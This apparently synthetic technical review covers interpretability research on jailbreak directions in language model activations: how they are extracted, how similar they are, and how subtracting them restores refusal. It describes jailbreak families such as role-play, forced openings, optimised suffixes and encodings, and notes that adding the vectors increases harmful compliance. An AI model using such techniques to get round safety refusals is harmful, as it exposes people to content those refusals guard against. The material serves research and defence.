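# Linear directions for jailbreak techniques in language model activations, and steering with them

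## Background on jailbreaks, activations and steering

A jailbreak technique is a repeatable way of changing a harmful request so that a language model answers it instead of refusing. Because one technique works on many requests, researchers have looked for a consistent shift that it causes in the model's activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes as it reads a prompt. A defender could measure such a shift to detect a jailbreak in progress, or subtract it to restore the refusal. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what a neural network's internal numbers represent.

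### Safety training and the ways around it

Developers first train a network to predict the next word in a very large body of text (pretraining). They then fine-tune it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and reward it for declining certain requests. This safety training changes what the model tends to say more than what it knows. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) cites an analysis of one common fine-tuning method, which found that the toxic material from pretraining remained in the network, where a jailbreak could reach it.

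In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) define a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden prompt P by submitting a modified prompt P′. They assume the attacker can interact with the model only through chat. Reading or editing activations requires access to the model's internals as it runs, so these methods are available to developers and to anyone working with an open model.

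The techniques fall into loose families. Role-play gives the model a character who lacks its usual restrictions. Forced openings make the answer begin with words of agreement, and a related technique forbids the phrases that refusals normally contain. Format tricks require an unusual style or data structure. Machine-optimised suffixes are near-gibberish strings that a search algorithm builds token by token. Splitting breaks sensitive words into fragments. Translation and encoding put the request into another language or a cipher. In persuasive rewriting, a second model rephrases the request with arguments or a false context, sometimes over several rounds. Real prompts often combine these techniques. Wei and colleagues point out that a widely shared role-play prompt also contained a forced opening, so two techniques with different names may share a component.

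Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work. The first, competing objectives, is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. If a prompt makes the model open its answer with cheerful agreement, a refusal becomes a very unlikely continuation. When the researchers replaced this forced opening with a neutral greeting, the attack's success on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6% of 32 harmful prompts. The difference is about five prompts, but it is in the direction the explanation predicts, and a similar test with the ban on refusal phrases reduced success from 25% to zero.

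The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn a skill, such as reading an encoding, without being trained to refuse harmful requests that use it. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand encoded requests, while the more capable GPT-4 understood them and answered about a third of the harmful ones.

Both models are long out of date, and Wei and colleagues could confirm their account only indirectly because the models were closed. No other account has clearly replaced it. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two proposed causes a prominent hypothesis but says the specific reasons for failure remain poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still bases its experiments on one of them, mismatched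 generalisation.

Both explanations concern training and don't specify what happens inside the model when a technique succeeds. Under competing objectives, the model would probably represent a request as harmful but comply because something else in the prompt has a stronger effect. Under mismatched generalisation, it may never represent the request as harmful. Distinguishing these cases requires examining the activations.

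### Activations as vectors

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers in most open chat models, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network (MLP) then works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there:

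x̃ = x + Attention(x and the earlier tokens' vectors)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The running sum is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and after the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Here, an activation means the residual-stream vector for one token at one layer. Researchers usually read it at the end of the prompt, either at the last token of the request or at the formatting markers the chat software adds after it. At that point, attention can draw on the whole request, and the model is about to start its answer.

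Two pieces of geometry recur throughout this research. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The projection of a vector a onto a direction is the part of a that lies along that direction. If r̂ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the projection is (a·r̂)r̂. For example, if a = (3, 4) and r̂ = (1, 0), the cosine similarity is 0.6 and the projection is (3, 0). Subtracting the projection from a leaves (0, 4), which has no component along r̂. Researchers call this subtraction projecting a direction out.

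Cosine similarity ignores the length of vectors. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) prefer it to distance in *COSMIC* because distance also penalises differences in how strongly a behaviour shows. The activations of language models tend to bunch together in a cone, which raises the cosine even between unrelated activations. A value of 0.5 is therefore less striking than it would be between random vectors with thousands of entries, which are almost always close to perpendicular. For this reason, Ball and colleagues included a vector for happiness as a control when they compared jailbreak techniques.

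### Linear representation and steering

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. It is the reason to expect directions for jailbreak techniques. Early evidence came from word vectors in 2013, where the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly matched the difference between "man" and "woman". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an activation as a point with a position along each of thousands of directions. For example, the activation for the Matterhorn could lie far along the directions for tallness, symmetry and pyramid shape.

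*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form is false, since some models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because any failure can be counted as an exception. Lee and colleagues show how much the definition of a feature matters with a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes (small classifiers that read activations) told white discs from black with only 62–75% accuracy, but told "my" discs from "your" discs with 99%. Lee and colleagues want each claim to name the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. By this standard, "role-play has a direction" is too vague to test, but an experiment can contradict a claim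 about role-play at layer 20 of one particular model, over a stated set of requests.

Lee and colleagues also stress that reading a feature out of an activation, as a probe does, doesn't show that the model uses it. Showing that it does requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activation and check whether the output changes to match.

Steering is the simplest such intervention. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, describe it in two steps. Researchers first obtain a vector v, typically by subtracting the average activation on examples without some behaviour from the average on examples with it. Then, while the model runs, they change the activation h at a chosen layer to

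h′ = h + αv

where the number α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes it away; the model's weights stay as they were. Most researchers steer somewhere in the middle layers, because that is where steering has worked best. Lee and colleagues note an awkward gap here, since the mathematical arguments for linear structure cover only the last layer, and why the middle layers do better is still an open problem.

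Much of the work on jailbreak directions started from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). In each of 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, they found a single direction that largely governs refusal. Removing the direction makes models refuse far less, and adding it makes them refuse harmless requests. With the direction added, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga could be dangerous.

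Arditi and colleagues found their "refusal direction" by contrasting harmful with harmless requests. Because a model normally refuses harmful requests, this contrast mixes whether a request is harmful with whether the model will refuse it. Zhao and colleagues separate the two. They find a refusal direction by contrasting harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered, and a harmfulness direction by contrasting harmful and harmless requests that it answered.

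### How researchers count a successful jailbreak

Nearly every result on these directions depends on an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge scores as producing the requested harmful content. Human judges are slow and expensive, so most studies automate the judging. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes how the automated methods have changed. Early studies searched the response for stock refusal phrases and counted any response without one as a success. Others used classifiers built to detect toxic text. More recent studies ask a language model to grade the response, often against a rubric.

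The absence of a refusal is poor evidence that an answer is harmful. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a translation technique with a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4, but the answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They then had people score 1,361 responses from 0 to 1 and compared these scores with those of automated judges. Counting every response without a refusal phrase as a full success overstated the scores by 0.48 on average, while the two best judges were within about 0.02. The overstatement arose partly because the techniques best at getting past refusal also tended to make the answers worse.

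Even a fairly good judge distorts the figure when real successes are rare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relation. If p is the true success rate, then on average

reported rate = (true positive rate × p) + (false positive rate × (1 − p))

Suppose a judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 20% of failures. A technique that truly works 10% of the time will appear to work 27% of the time. The judge's error rates can also differ between techniques, for example because gibberish suffixes produce strange responses, and this alone can make one technique look stronger than another. Repeated attempts also raise the measured success rate. A prompt that succeeds on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of a best-of-392 score with a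 single-try score.

Studies disagree about how accurate current judges are. Mu tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. The best agreed with people on 92% and 95% of them, and HarmBench, a widely used classifier, agreed on 88% of the first set. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. Its human labellers reviewed 6,642 responses to attacks that one judge had flagged as harmful, and confirmed only 1,437 of them, roughly 22%. On a balanced selection of these responses, four judges, including HarmBench, did little better than chance. The selection explains some of the gap, because it leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The errors still matter, because an attack success rate counts the flagged responses.

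In work on directions, the practical solution is to read the outputs. Ball and colleagues used two judge models to decide which techniques worked well enough to build vectors from, and checked responses by hand in their main steering experiments. The splitting technique scored 86% on one model, but when they read the responses, they found that the model was often just repeating the question, so they dropped the technique for that model.

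### One direction, several or none

A jailbreak vector is the average difference between a model's activations on requests with a technique applied and on the same requests without it. Each technique, such as role-play or gibberish suffixes, might have its own direction. A defender would then need a vector for every technique and would have no protection against new ones. The techniques might instead share a direction, as Ball and colleagues suggest, though other results put this in doubt. Subtracting a single vector from the activations, or monitoring how far they point along it, could then stop techniques that nobody has invented yet. A third possibility is that a technique's effect has no simple linear form and shifts activations in different directions for different requests. A fixed vector would then help on some prompts and do nothing or cause damage on others, and control would require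 detectors that can follow a curved boundary, or changes to training.

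## How a direction for a jailbreak technique is extracted

Researchers extract a direction by collecting two sets of prompts that differ in some respect, recording the model's activations on both, and reducing the differences to one vector. Published methods differ in which prompts they compare and how they reduce the differences, so two vectors with similar names can represent quite different things.

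### Averaging the differences

Ball and colleagues use the most common recipe, the mean difference. They wrote each harmful request in two versions, one plain and one with a jailbreak technique applied. In one pair, the plain version asks what tools one needs to cut down a stop sign, and the jailbroken version asks for a Wikipedia article on that topic. They ran both versions through the model, recorded the residual-stream activation at the last token of the instruction, and subtracted the plain activation from the jailbroken one. Averaging over N pairs gives the jailbreak vector for that technique at that layer:

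v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(jailbroken request i) − h(plain request i)]

They used 282 pairs for each technique and read the activations about halfway up the model, at layer 14, 16 or 20 depending on its size.

Both versions of a request share its topic, so subtraction cancels much of it. Averaging the differences across requests then removes most of what is specific to individual requests. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) also describes an earlier version of the method, which used a single pair and so could not average out these details.

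The average also includes requests on which the technique failed. For example, one technique hides the request among several poetry-writing tasks. On Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, it worked on about 115 of the 352 requests in the full dataset, so at least about 167 of the 282 pairs used to compute its vector must be failures. The vector therefore measures the technique's average effect on the activations, whether or not the model complied.

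*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason for averaging, stated as a theorem. Let dᵢ be the difference in pair i. The best single vector v to add to every activation in one set is the one that brings them closest to their partners in the other, as measured by the average of ‖dᵢ − v‖². The derivative of this average is zero only when the terms (dᵢ − v) sum to zero, so v is the mean of the dᵢ.

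They also compared extraction methods on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, using multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours. The mean difference gave the highest accuracy on all seven. For refusal it reached 90%, compared with 80% for a vector made from a classifier's weights and 64% for the main axis of variation among the differences. None of the seven behaviours was a jailbreak technique, so these results only indirectly support using the mean difference for jailbreak techniques.

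The theorem applies to the average miss and gives no guarantee for any single request. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which applies steering to a network trained on particle-physics data, notes that individual pairs can respond strongly in opposite directions and cancel in the mean. If a jailbreak technique did this to a model's activations, its jailbreak vector would be short even though the technique moved the activations for every request a long way.

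### Taking the top singular vector

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, reduce the differences in another way, as part of a defence that detects and corrects jailbreaks. They extract a "jailbreak concept" by comparing jailbroken prompts with plain harmful ones, and a "toxic concept" by comparing either harmful or jailbroken prompts with benign ones. For the jailbreak concept, the steps at a given layer are:

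1. Take N jailbroken prompts and N plain harmful prompts, and pair them at random.
2. Record the activation at the last token of each prompt, subtract within each pair, and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix D.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of D and keep the top singular vector v. This is the vector of length 1 that makes Σᵢ(dᵢ·v)² as large as possible.
4. Multiply v by the model's output matrix W, which normally converts the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and list the highest-scoring tokens.

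The last step, scores = Wᵀv, roughly translates the direction into words. Zhang and colleagues chose N = 30. The table shows the words they obtained for nine techniques at layer 24 of Mistral-7B, an open model with 32 layers.

| Technique | Jailbroken compared with harmful | Jailbroken compared with benign |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts collected from social media | understood, Hello, received, interpreted | understood, received, Received, hell |
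| Optimised suffix (GCG) | CHANT, Subject, plaat, bekan | caution, warning, disclaimer, warn |
| Template plus optimised suffix (SAA) | sure, Sure, mystery, CHANT | sure, Sure, sorry, assured |
| Evolved role-play template (AutoDAN) | character, protagon, persona, imagined | character, persona, caution, disclaimer |
| Rewriting by a second model (PAIR) | yes, sure, Sure, Subject | caution, warning, disclaimer, ethica |
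| Splitting and reassembly (DrAttack) | sure, Sure, response, Response | caution, sorry, unfortunately, Sorry |
| Indirect clues (Puzzler) | bekan, occas, CHANT, plaat | bekan, implement, pdata, erste |
| Translation into Zulu | CHANT, translate, IMIT, translated | translate, sorry, transl, Translation |
| Base64 encoding | decode, interpretation, received, reception | decode, base, received, unfortunately |

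Comparing plain harmful prompts with benign ones gave the words "caution", "warning", "disclaimer" and "ethical". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harm in a jailbroken prompt, and that the technique adds something that pushes it to comply. The rows for PAIR and DrAttack fit this reading well, with warnings in one column and agreement in the other.

Other rows don't fit. Zhang and colleagues list GCG among the techniques whose words express agreement, but its words in the middle column are mostly unreadable and none expresses agreement. Puzzler's words are mostly unreadable in both columns, even though the researchers had removed unreadable characters, and the one plain English word, "implement", expresses neither a warning nor agreement. "CHANT" appears for four techniques as different as translation and an optimised suffix, so it may reflect a quirk of the model's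 vocabulary more than anything the techniques share. The words also depend on the model. On Vicuna 7B, those for GCG were "sure", "Sure", "zyma" and "start", which are closer to what the researchers expected.

Even the readable words have more than one possible explanation. "Sure" could reflect a push towards compliance. "Translate", "decode" and "character" describe the task the wrapper sets, and would presumably also appear for a harmless Zulu sentence or harmless role-play. On the two Vicuna models, the words for the Zulu technique included "Ubuntu", "Johannes" and "African", which look like associations with the language and where people speak it.

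### Why the two recipes can disagree

A small example shows how far apart the mean and the top singular vector can be. Suppose there are only two pairs and two coordinates, and the differences are (1, 2) and (1, −2). The mean is (1, 0), because the second coordinate cancels. To find the top singular vector, compare the sums of squares along the two axes:

along (1, 0): 1² + 1² = 2

along (0, 1): 2² + (−2)² = 8

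The matrix DᵀD has these sums on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so no direction gives a sum larger than 8. The top singular vector is therefore (0, 1), which is at right angles to the mean. It lies entirely along the second coordinate, where the two pairs differ most, and has no component along the first, which holds the shift they share.

If the differences were (3, 2) and (3, −2), the sums would be 18 and 8, and both recipes would return (1, 0). In general, with m for the mean difference,

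(1/N) Σᵢ(dᵢ·v)² = (m·v)² + variance of the dᵢ·v

so the singular vector follows the shared shift when that shift is large compared with the spread among pairs. When the spread is larger, it can follow the spread.

Random pairing makes a large spread in the differences more likely. It doesn't affect their mean, which equals the difference of the two group means however the prompts are matched, but it does affect the singular vector. For example, subtracting the activations for a plain request about fraud from those for a jailbroken request about weapons gives a row that contains the difference in topic as well as the effect of the technique. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ideal pairs would differ in a single concept, but argue from their detection results that random pairs are good enough. Those results show that the vector separates the two groups of prompts they tested, but differences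 in topic or format could contribute to that separation.

Principal component analysis is closely related to this method but usually adds a step. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) first centres the rows by subtracting their mean, then extracts the leading directions. Centring removes the shared shift m. It turns (3, 2) and (3, −2) into (0, 2) and (0, −2), so the leading direction is again (0, 1). Im and Li saw something similar in real activations for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. The positive and negative examples differed along a direction almost perpendicular to the principal component of their differences.

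Singular vectors and principal components have no natural sign, because v and −v fit the data equally well. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, chooses the sign by projecting both sets of activations onto v and reversing v if the positive set has the lower average. The pseudocode for JBShield has no such step before it translates v into words, where reversing v would put the lowest-scoring tokens at the top.

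### Keeping only the consistent coordinates

*Revisiting Jailbreaking for Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that does almost the opposite of following the spread. Li, Wang and colleagues wanted to find the activity behind a model's refusals, which they called its "safety patterns". They wrote 90 pairs of questions on nine themes, each with a malicious question and a benign one in nearly the same wording. One pair is about ways to poison a dog and ways to pamper it. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it refused the malicious question and answered the benign one.

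They then took the difference in activations at the last token, malicious minus benign, at every layer. For each coordinate t of the activation they computed the mean μₜ and the variance σₜ² of the difference across pairs. They ranked the coordinates by variance, kept the fraction α with the lowest variance, and set the rest to zero:

safety patternₜ = μₜ if coordinate t is among the αH with the lowest variance, and 0 otherwise

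where H is the number of coordinates. The idea is that a coordinate tied to safety should change by about the same amount whether the question concerns dogs or banking, while one tied to the topic will jump around. In the example with differences (1, 2) and (1, −2), the first coordinate has zero variance and the second a variance of 4. Keeping one coordinate gives (1, 0), the same answer as the mean.

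But low variance is an imperfect test of relevance. A coordinate that hardly responds to anything also has low variance and will pass, although it adds almost nothing to the pattern. A coordinate with a large and reliable shift may fail because its values are large in general. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation would handle these cases better. The variance estimates also need enough data. Li and colleagues found that patterns built from few pairs included irrelevant coordinates and disrupted the model's text.

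Changing the strength of the pattern changed how readily the models refused but barely affected their scores on general knowledge tests. On a Llama 2 model, accuracy on one such test was 47.0% before the change and 46.9% after. To check their choice of coordinates, Li and colleagues repeated the edit with random coordinates and with the highest-variance ones. In the example they print, both alternatives produced strings of broken words, while the low-variance pattern left the text fluent. In a visualisation, adding the pattern moved prompts with optimised suffixes towards the region of plainly malicious questions, which suggests that the pattern could be used for defence.

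These results concern harm and refusal. The recipe includes no jailbreak technique, because neither question in a pair has a wrapper. The researchers kept only pairs in which the model refused the malicious question and answered the benign one, so the pattern mixes harm with refusal, as the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues does.

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) first group Li and colleagues with Ball and colleagues as having searched for directions that correspond to jailbreak techniques. A little further on, they correctly describe Li and colleagues' work as a study of harmful versus benign behaviour instead.

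### Using the weights of a probe

Kirch and colleagues themselves ask what distinguishes jailbreaks that work from jailbreaks that fail. They applied 35 techniques to 300 harmful requests, had the HarmBench judge label each response, and balanced the data so that half the examples were successes. They then trained a logistic probe on the activation x at the last token of the prompt:

predicted probability of success = sigmoid(w·x + w₀)

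The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The predicted chance of success rises fastest in the direction of the weight vector w, so w can serve as a steering vector. The main probes used activations averaged over all layers.

A probe's weights answer a different question from a mean difference. Training rewards w for separating the two groups, and a coordinate on which they differ by a little but very reliably may be more useful for this than one with a larger, noisier difference. If both groups form bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear separator is proportional to

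Σ⁻¹(mean of successes − mean of failures)

Suppose the mean activations for failed and successful jailbreaks differ by 1 on each of two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances of 1 and 4. The mean difference is (1, 1), but the probe's direction is (1, ¼). Moving an activation along (1, ¼) raises the probe's score the most for a given distance, but this is not the direction from the average failure to the average success.

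With little data, the weights can also fit chance patterns in the sample. Im and Li show that when the weights start at zero, the first training step moves them close to the direction of the mean difference, and later steps can move them away from it. Some classifiers always use the mean difference. One of the probes in *JailbreakLens* (2024) assigns a prompt to the class, safe or harmful, whose average activation is nearer to the prompt's own. This amounts to projecting the prompt's activation onto the mean difference and applying a threshold.

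### How each choice changes the meaning

The choice of contrast matters most. When researchers subtract activations on plain requests from activations on jailbroken ones, the result includes everything the technique changes on average, even changes unrelated to compliance. Researchers can extract a vector even for a wrapper that almost never works. As a control, Ball and colleagues built one from Italian translations of the requests, which jailbroke Qwen 14B less than 1% of the time.

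Comparing successful jailbreak attempts with failed ones ties the vector to the outcome, but the two groups also differ in other ways. Kirch and colleagues paired every request with every technique, so a technique's effect isn't confused with the effect of particular requests. However, the successes still come mostly from the stronger techniques. On Gemma 7B, the median technique succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 35%, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting the wording of the best techniques. Comparing successes and failures within a single technique would keep the wording around the request the same, but the successes would probably contain more of the milder requests.

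What the model has computed depends on the token position where researchers read its activations. At the end of the request, a jailbroken prompt may have a piece of gibberish or an opening bracket where the plain one has a question mark, so part of the difference in activations comes only from those tokens. Reading at the formatting markers after the request avoids this problem because they are the same in both versions. However, Arditi and colleagues linked activations at these markers to the decision to refuse, so a vector extracted there may reflect the coming answer more than the request. Ball and colleagues therefore also computed a version of their harmfulness vector by averaging over every token of the instruction.

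Researchers often extract a vector at one position and apply it at others. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses separate symbols for the extraction and injection positions, but in its main tests both are just before the answer. Ball and colleagues extract their vectors at the end of the instruction but subtract them at every token, including those of the answer. If this works, the vector has a useful effect at the other positions even though no activations from them were used to build it.

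Ball and colleagues follow the usual practice of using a middle layer, while Zhang and colleagues compute the average cosine similarity between the two groups of prompts at every layer and choose the layer where it is lowest. This measure does not distinguish differences in format from differences in meaning. The vectors that Zhang and colleagues translate into words come from late layers, such as layer 24 of 32 in Mistral-7B and the last layer of Llama 3 8B. Activations in late layers are close to the model's next word, so a vector that translates to "sure" may indicate little more than that the model is about to write "Sure". The translation is less trustworthy in earlier layers because the output matrix operates on the final layer's activations.

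The length of a mean difference m is the size of the average shift in activations. Ball and colleagues rescale all their vectors to the same length before steering to make the comparison between techniques fair, which discards how far each technique moved the activations. A singular vector v always has length 1, so the steering strength must be set separately. Zhang and colleagues use the difference between the two groups' average projections onto v, which equals m·v. They therefore subtract (m·v)v, the projection of the mean difference onto the singular vector. This product is the same for v and −v, so the arbitrary sign of v doesn't affect the correction. In the example where v was perpendicular to m, the strength would be zero and the correction would do nothing.

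### What else a wrapper changes

A jailbreak wrapper makes a prompt longer, and often alters its format, language and apparent subject as well. One way to see the problem is to split the difference for pair i into three parts:

dᵢ = t + c + eᵢ

Here t is the change that leads the model to comply, c is every other change that the wrapper makes equally to all requests, and eᵢ is the change specific to request i. Averaging over many pairs shrinks the eᵢ term towards zero and leaves t + c. Adding more pairs doesn't remove c, because the wrapper is present in every pair.

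There are signs that c is substantial. In *Jailbreak steering generalization*, a blog post on an early version of their work, Ball and Panickssery (2024) plotted the activation differences for many techniques at layer 20. The differences clustered by the kind of wrapper, such as a persona, a fictional setting or a change of style, as one would expect if they contain a good deal of the wrapper's content.

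Harmful-versus-harmless contrasts have a similar problem when the two sets come from different sources. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell malicious prompts from benign ones and got at least 98% accuracy on prompts from the same datasets. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts but keep their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the malicious set AdvBench and the benign set Alpaca, wrongly flagged about 79% of these harmless rewrites as malicious. When GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites, the error rate fell to 4%.

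JBShield also takes most of its harmful prompts from AdvBench and all of its benign prompts from Alpaca, so its toxic concept may contain some of the same difference in phrasing. The comparison isn't exact, since Wang and colleagues used the last layer and a different kind of classifier. JBShield's jailbreak concept is less likely to contain this difference, because most of the jailbroken prompts come from the same harmful requests as the plain ones, though it still includes everything the wrapper adds.

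Such contamination also makes steering less effective. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a toy experiment in which an irrelevant topic planted in the training data reduced the effect of an ordinary steering vector by 46%. Projecting the vector onto directions that vary with the target concept, while suppressing directions that other classes share, reduced this loss of effect to 12%.

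The most direct control is to match the text of the two prompts in each pair. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), the paired prompts share a template and differ only in whether the behaviour is present. Ball and colleagues similarly had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with most of the same words for their harmfulness vector. The prompts for a jailbreak vector can't be fully matched, because the wrapper is the thing under study.

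Putting harmless requests into the same wrappers gets around part of this. Zhang and colleagues took 850 role-play prompts from AutoDAN and replaced the malicious content with benign content. On Llama 2 7B, their detector found the toxic concept in only 3% of them. On Mistral-7B and Vicuna 13B it found it in 81%, although nothing harmful remained. On those two models, the supposed direction for harm responds to the wrapper, or to something that tends to accompany it. One could also use such prompts to correct a jailbreak vector:

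(wrapped harmful − plain harmful) − (wrapped harmless − plain harmless)

The second bracket estimates the wrapper's effect on any request, and subtracting it would remove much of c. It could also remove some of t if the wrapper makes the model more compliant in general.

Control vectors help test whether any disturbance of the activations would produce the same effect. Ball and colleagues steer with a random vector of the same length as the jailbreak vectors, and use the Italian vector and a happiness vector as baselines for similarity. The Italian vector is the stricter baseline because it is extracted from the same requests by the same method. It shares with the jailbreak vectors any effect of rewording a harmful request, though its rewording does not make the model comply.

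Ball and colleagues built jailbreak vectors only from techniques that worked, apart from the Italian control. Their data also contained closer controls, because several pairs of wrappers were nearly identical but had very different effects. On Vicuna 13B, a wrapper that forced the model to open with gleeful agreement succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 8% when the forced opening was "Hello!" A list of rules against apologies and refusal phrases succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 5% when the list was rewritten to permit them. Suffixes optimised for the model and the request succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 3% for a ready-made suffix. Panickssery explained in a comment on the post that the 3% came from reusing existing suffixes without optimising them again. Subtracting the vector of a failed wrapper from that of its successful near-twin would cancel most of the effect of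 their shared length and format, and leave a much better estimate of the part that changes the model's answer.

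## How similar the directions are, and whether one cancels another

In a study first posted in June 2024 and published in its final form in March 2026, Ball and colleagues measured how closely the vectors for different jailbreak techniques point the same way. They also subtracted one technique's vector while a model answered prompts that used another. The vectors can be compared in these ways even though each contains some of its wrapper's content.

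The researchers combined 352 harmful requests with 26 ways of modifying them. Most of the modifications come from *Jailbroken*, but they left out its encodings and anything that needs a system prompt or several turns of conversation. Vicuna 13B, Vicuna 7B, Qwen 1.5 14B and MPT 7B are easy to jailbreak. Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B resist most of the techniques, so for these the researchers added a strong attack that combines several techniques. All seven models refuse the vast majority of the unmodified requests.

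### Cosine similarity between the vectors

In the four susceptible models, every pair of jailbreak vectors had a positive cosine similarity, with averages between 0.49 and 0.66. Similarity was highest in Qwen 14B and Vicuna 13B, and Ball and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent jailbreaks more consistently. They base this on four models from three families, and only the two Vicuna models differ mainly in size.

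These values are far from what chance would give. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) calculates that the cosine between two random directions in 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.020. But vectors unrelated to jailbreaks can also have cosines in this range. The same study built steering vectors for several kinds of cue planted in test questions, and on one model three of these vectors had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with each other.

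The way Ball and colleagues built their vectors also raises the cosines, because every vector subtracts the activations for the same plain requests. Let a and b be the average activations under two techniques and p the average for the plain requests. The vectors are a − p and b − p. Suppose a, b and p have equal length and are all at right angles, so that the techniques have nothing in common. Then

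(a − p)·(b − p) = ‖p‖²

and each vector has length √2 ‖p‖, which gives a cosine of 0.5. Two techniques can therefore look similar just because both move the activation away from where a plain request would put it. Real activations are not at right angles, so 0.5 is only an illustration of how large this effect could be.

The control vector for Italian translations, which rarely jailbreak these models, had a markedly lower cosine similarity with the jailbreak vectors than they had with each other, and the control vector for happiness had a lower one still. The gap was smaller in MPT 7B. The Italian vector was computed by subtracting activations for the same plain requests, so its lower similarity suggests that the shared baseline doesn't fully explain why the jailbreak vectors are similar. This evidence is not conclusive, because a translated question still ends in a question mark, while many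 of the jailbreak wrappers change the last token and probably move its activation much further.

### Subtracting one technique's vector from another's prompts

The transfer test matters more because it checks whether the vectors change the model's behavior. For each technique, Ball and colleagues picked 20 successful jailbreak prompts that they had not used to build that technique's vector. They subtracted each jailbreak vector in turn, and a random vector of the same length as a control, then judged the new answers with a classifier and by hand.

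The attack success rate before steering is always 100%, because the researchers chose only prompts that had worked. The table gives the rate after steering. Each range covers the averages for the different jailbreak vectors.

| Model | Vectors | Prompts | Success with a jailbreak vector subtracted | Success with a random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 13 | 260 | 0–13% | 66% |
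| Vicuna 7B | 13 | 260 | 0–14% | 57% |
| Qwen 14B | 12 | 240 | 0–1% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 14 | 280 | 0–11% | 71% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2 | 37 | 0% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 37 | 0–5% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 50 | 9–18% | 57% |

The averages include each vector's effect on prompts that use its own technique, which doesn't measure transfer. Without those prompts, the worst average in the four susceptible models rises slightly, from 13.8% to 15.0%. On Qwen 14B, only three of 2,880 steered answers were still harmful.

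The vector for optimised suffixes gives the most convincing evidence of transfer between techniques. It stopped every prompt of every technique on both Vicuna models and on Qwen 14B, even though gibberish suffixes share no wording with role-play or style rules. Transfer is less surprising between techniques that overlap, such as the bans on refusal phrases and on long words, which use the same template, with a list of rules before the request and a reminder after it.

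Individual pairs vary more than the averages. On Vicuna 13B, 35% of the jailbreak prompts that ban long words still worked after steering with the vector for requests framed as Wikipedia articles, but none of the Wikipedia prompts worked after steering with the long-word vector. On MPT 7B, 55% of the long-word prompts still worked after steering with the vector for a second version of the Wikipedia technique. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the same whichever one is used for steering, so it can't explain a difference like the one on Vicuna 13B.

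The Llama results support the same conclusion, but with much less data. Few techniques work on these models, so the researchers had only two or three vectors per model and 15 to 20 prompts per technique. On Llama 3.2 3B, when the researchers steered with the vector for hiding a request among unrelated tasks, jailbreaks still succeeded 18% of the time on average across three techniques, with a standard deviation of 31 points. Those figures are possible only if the vector stopped every prompt of two techniques and failed on about half the prompts of the third.

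Adding the vectors instead of subtracting them has the opposite effect and makes the models more willing to answer harmful requests.

### The effect of the layer and the cost to general ability

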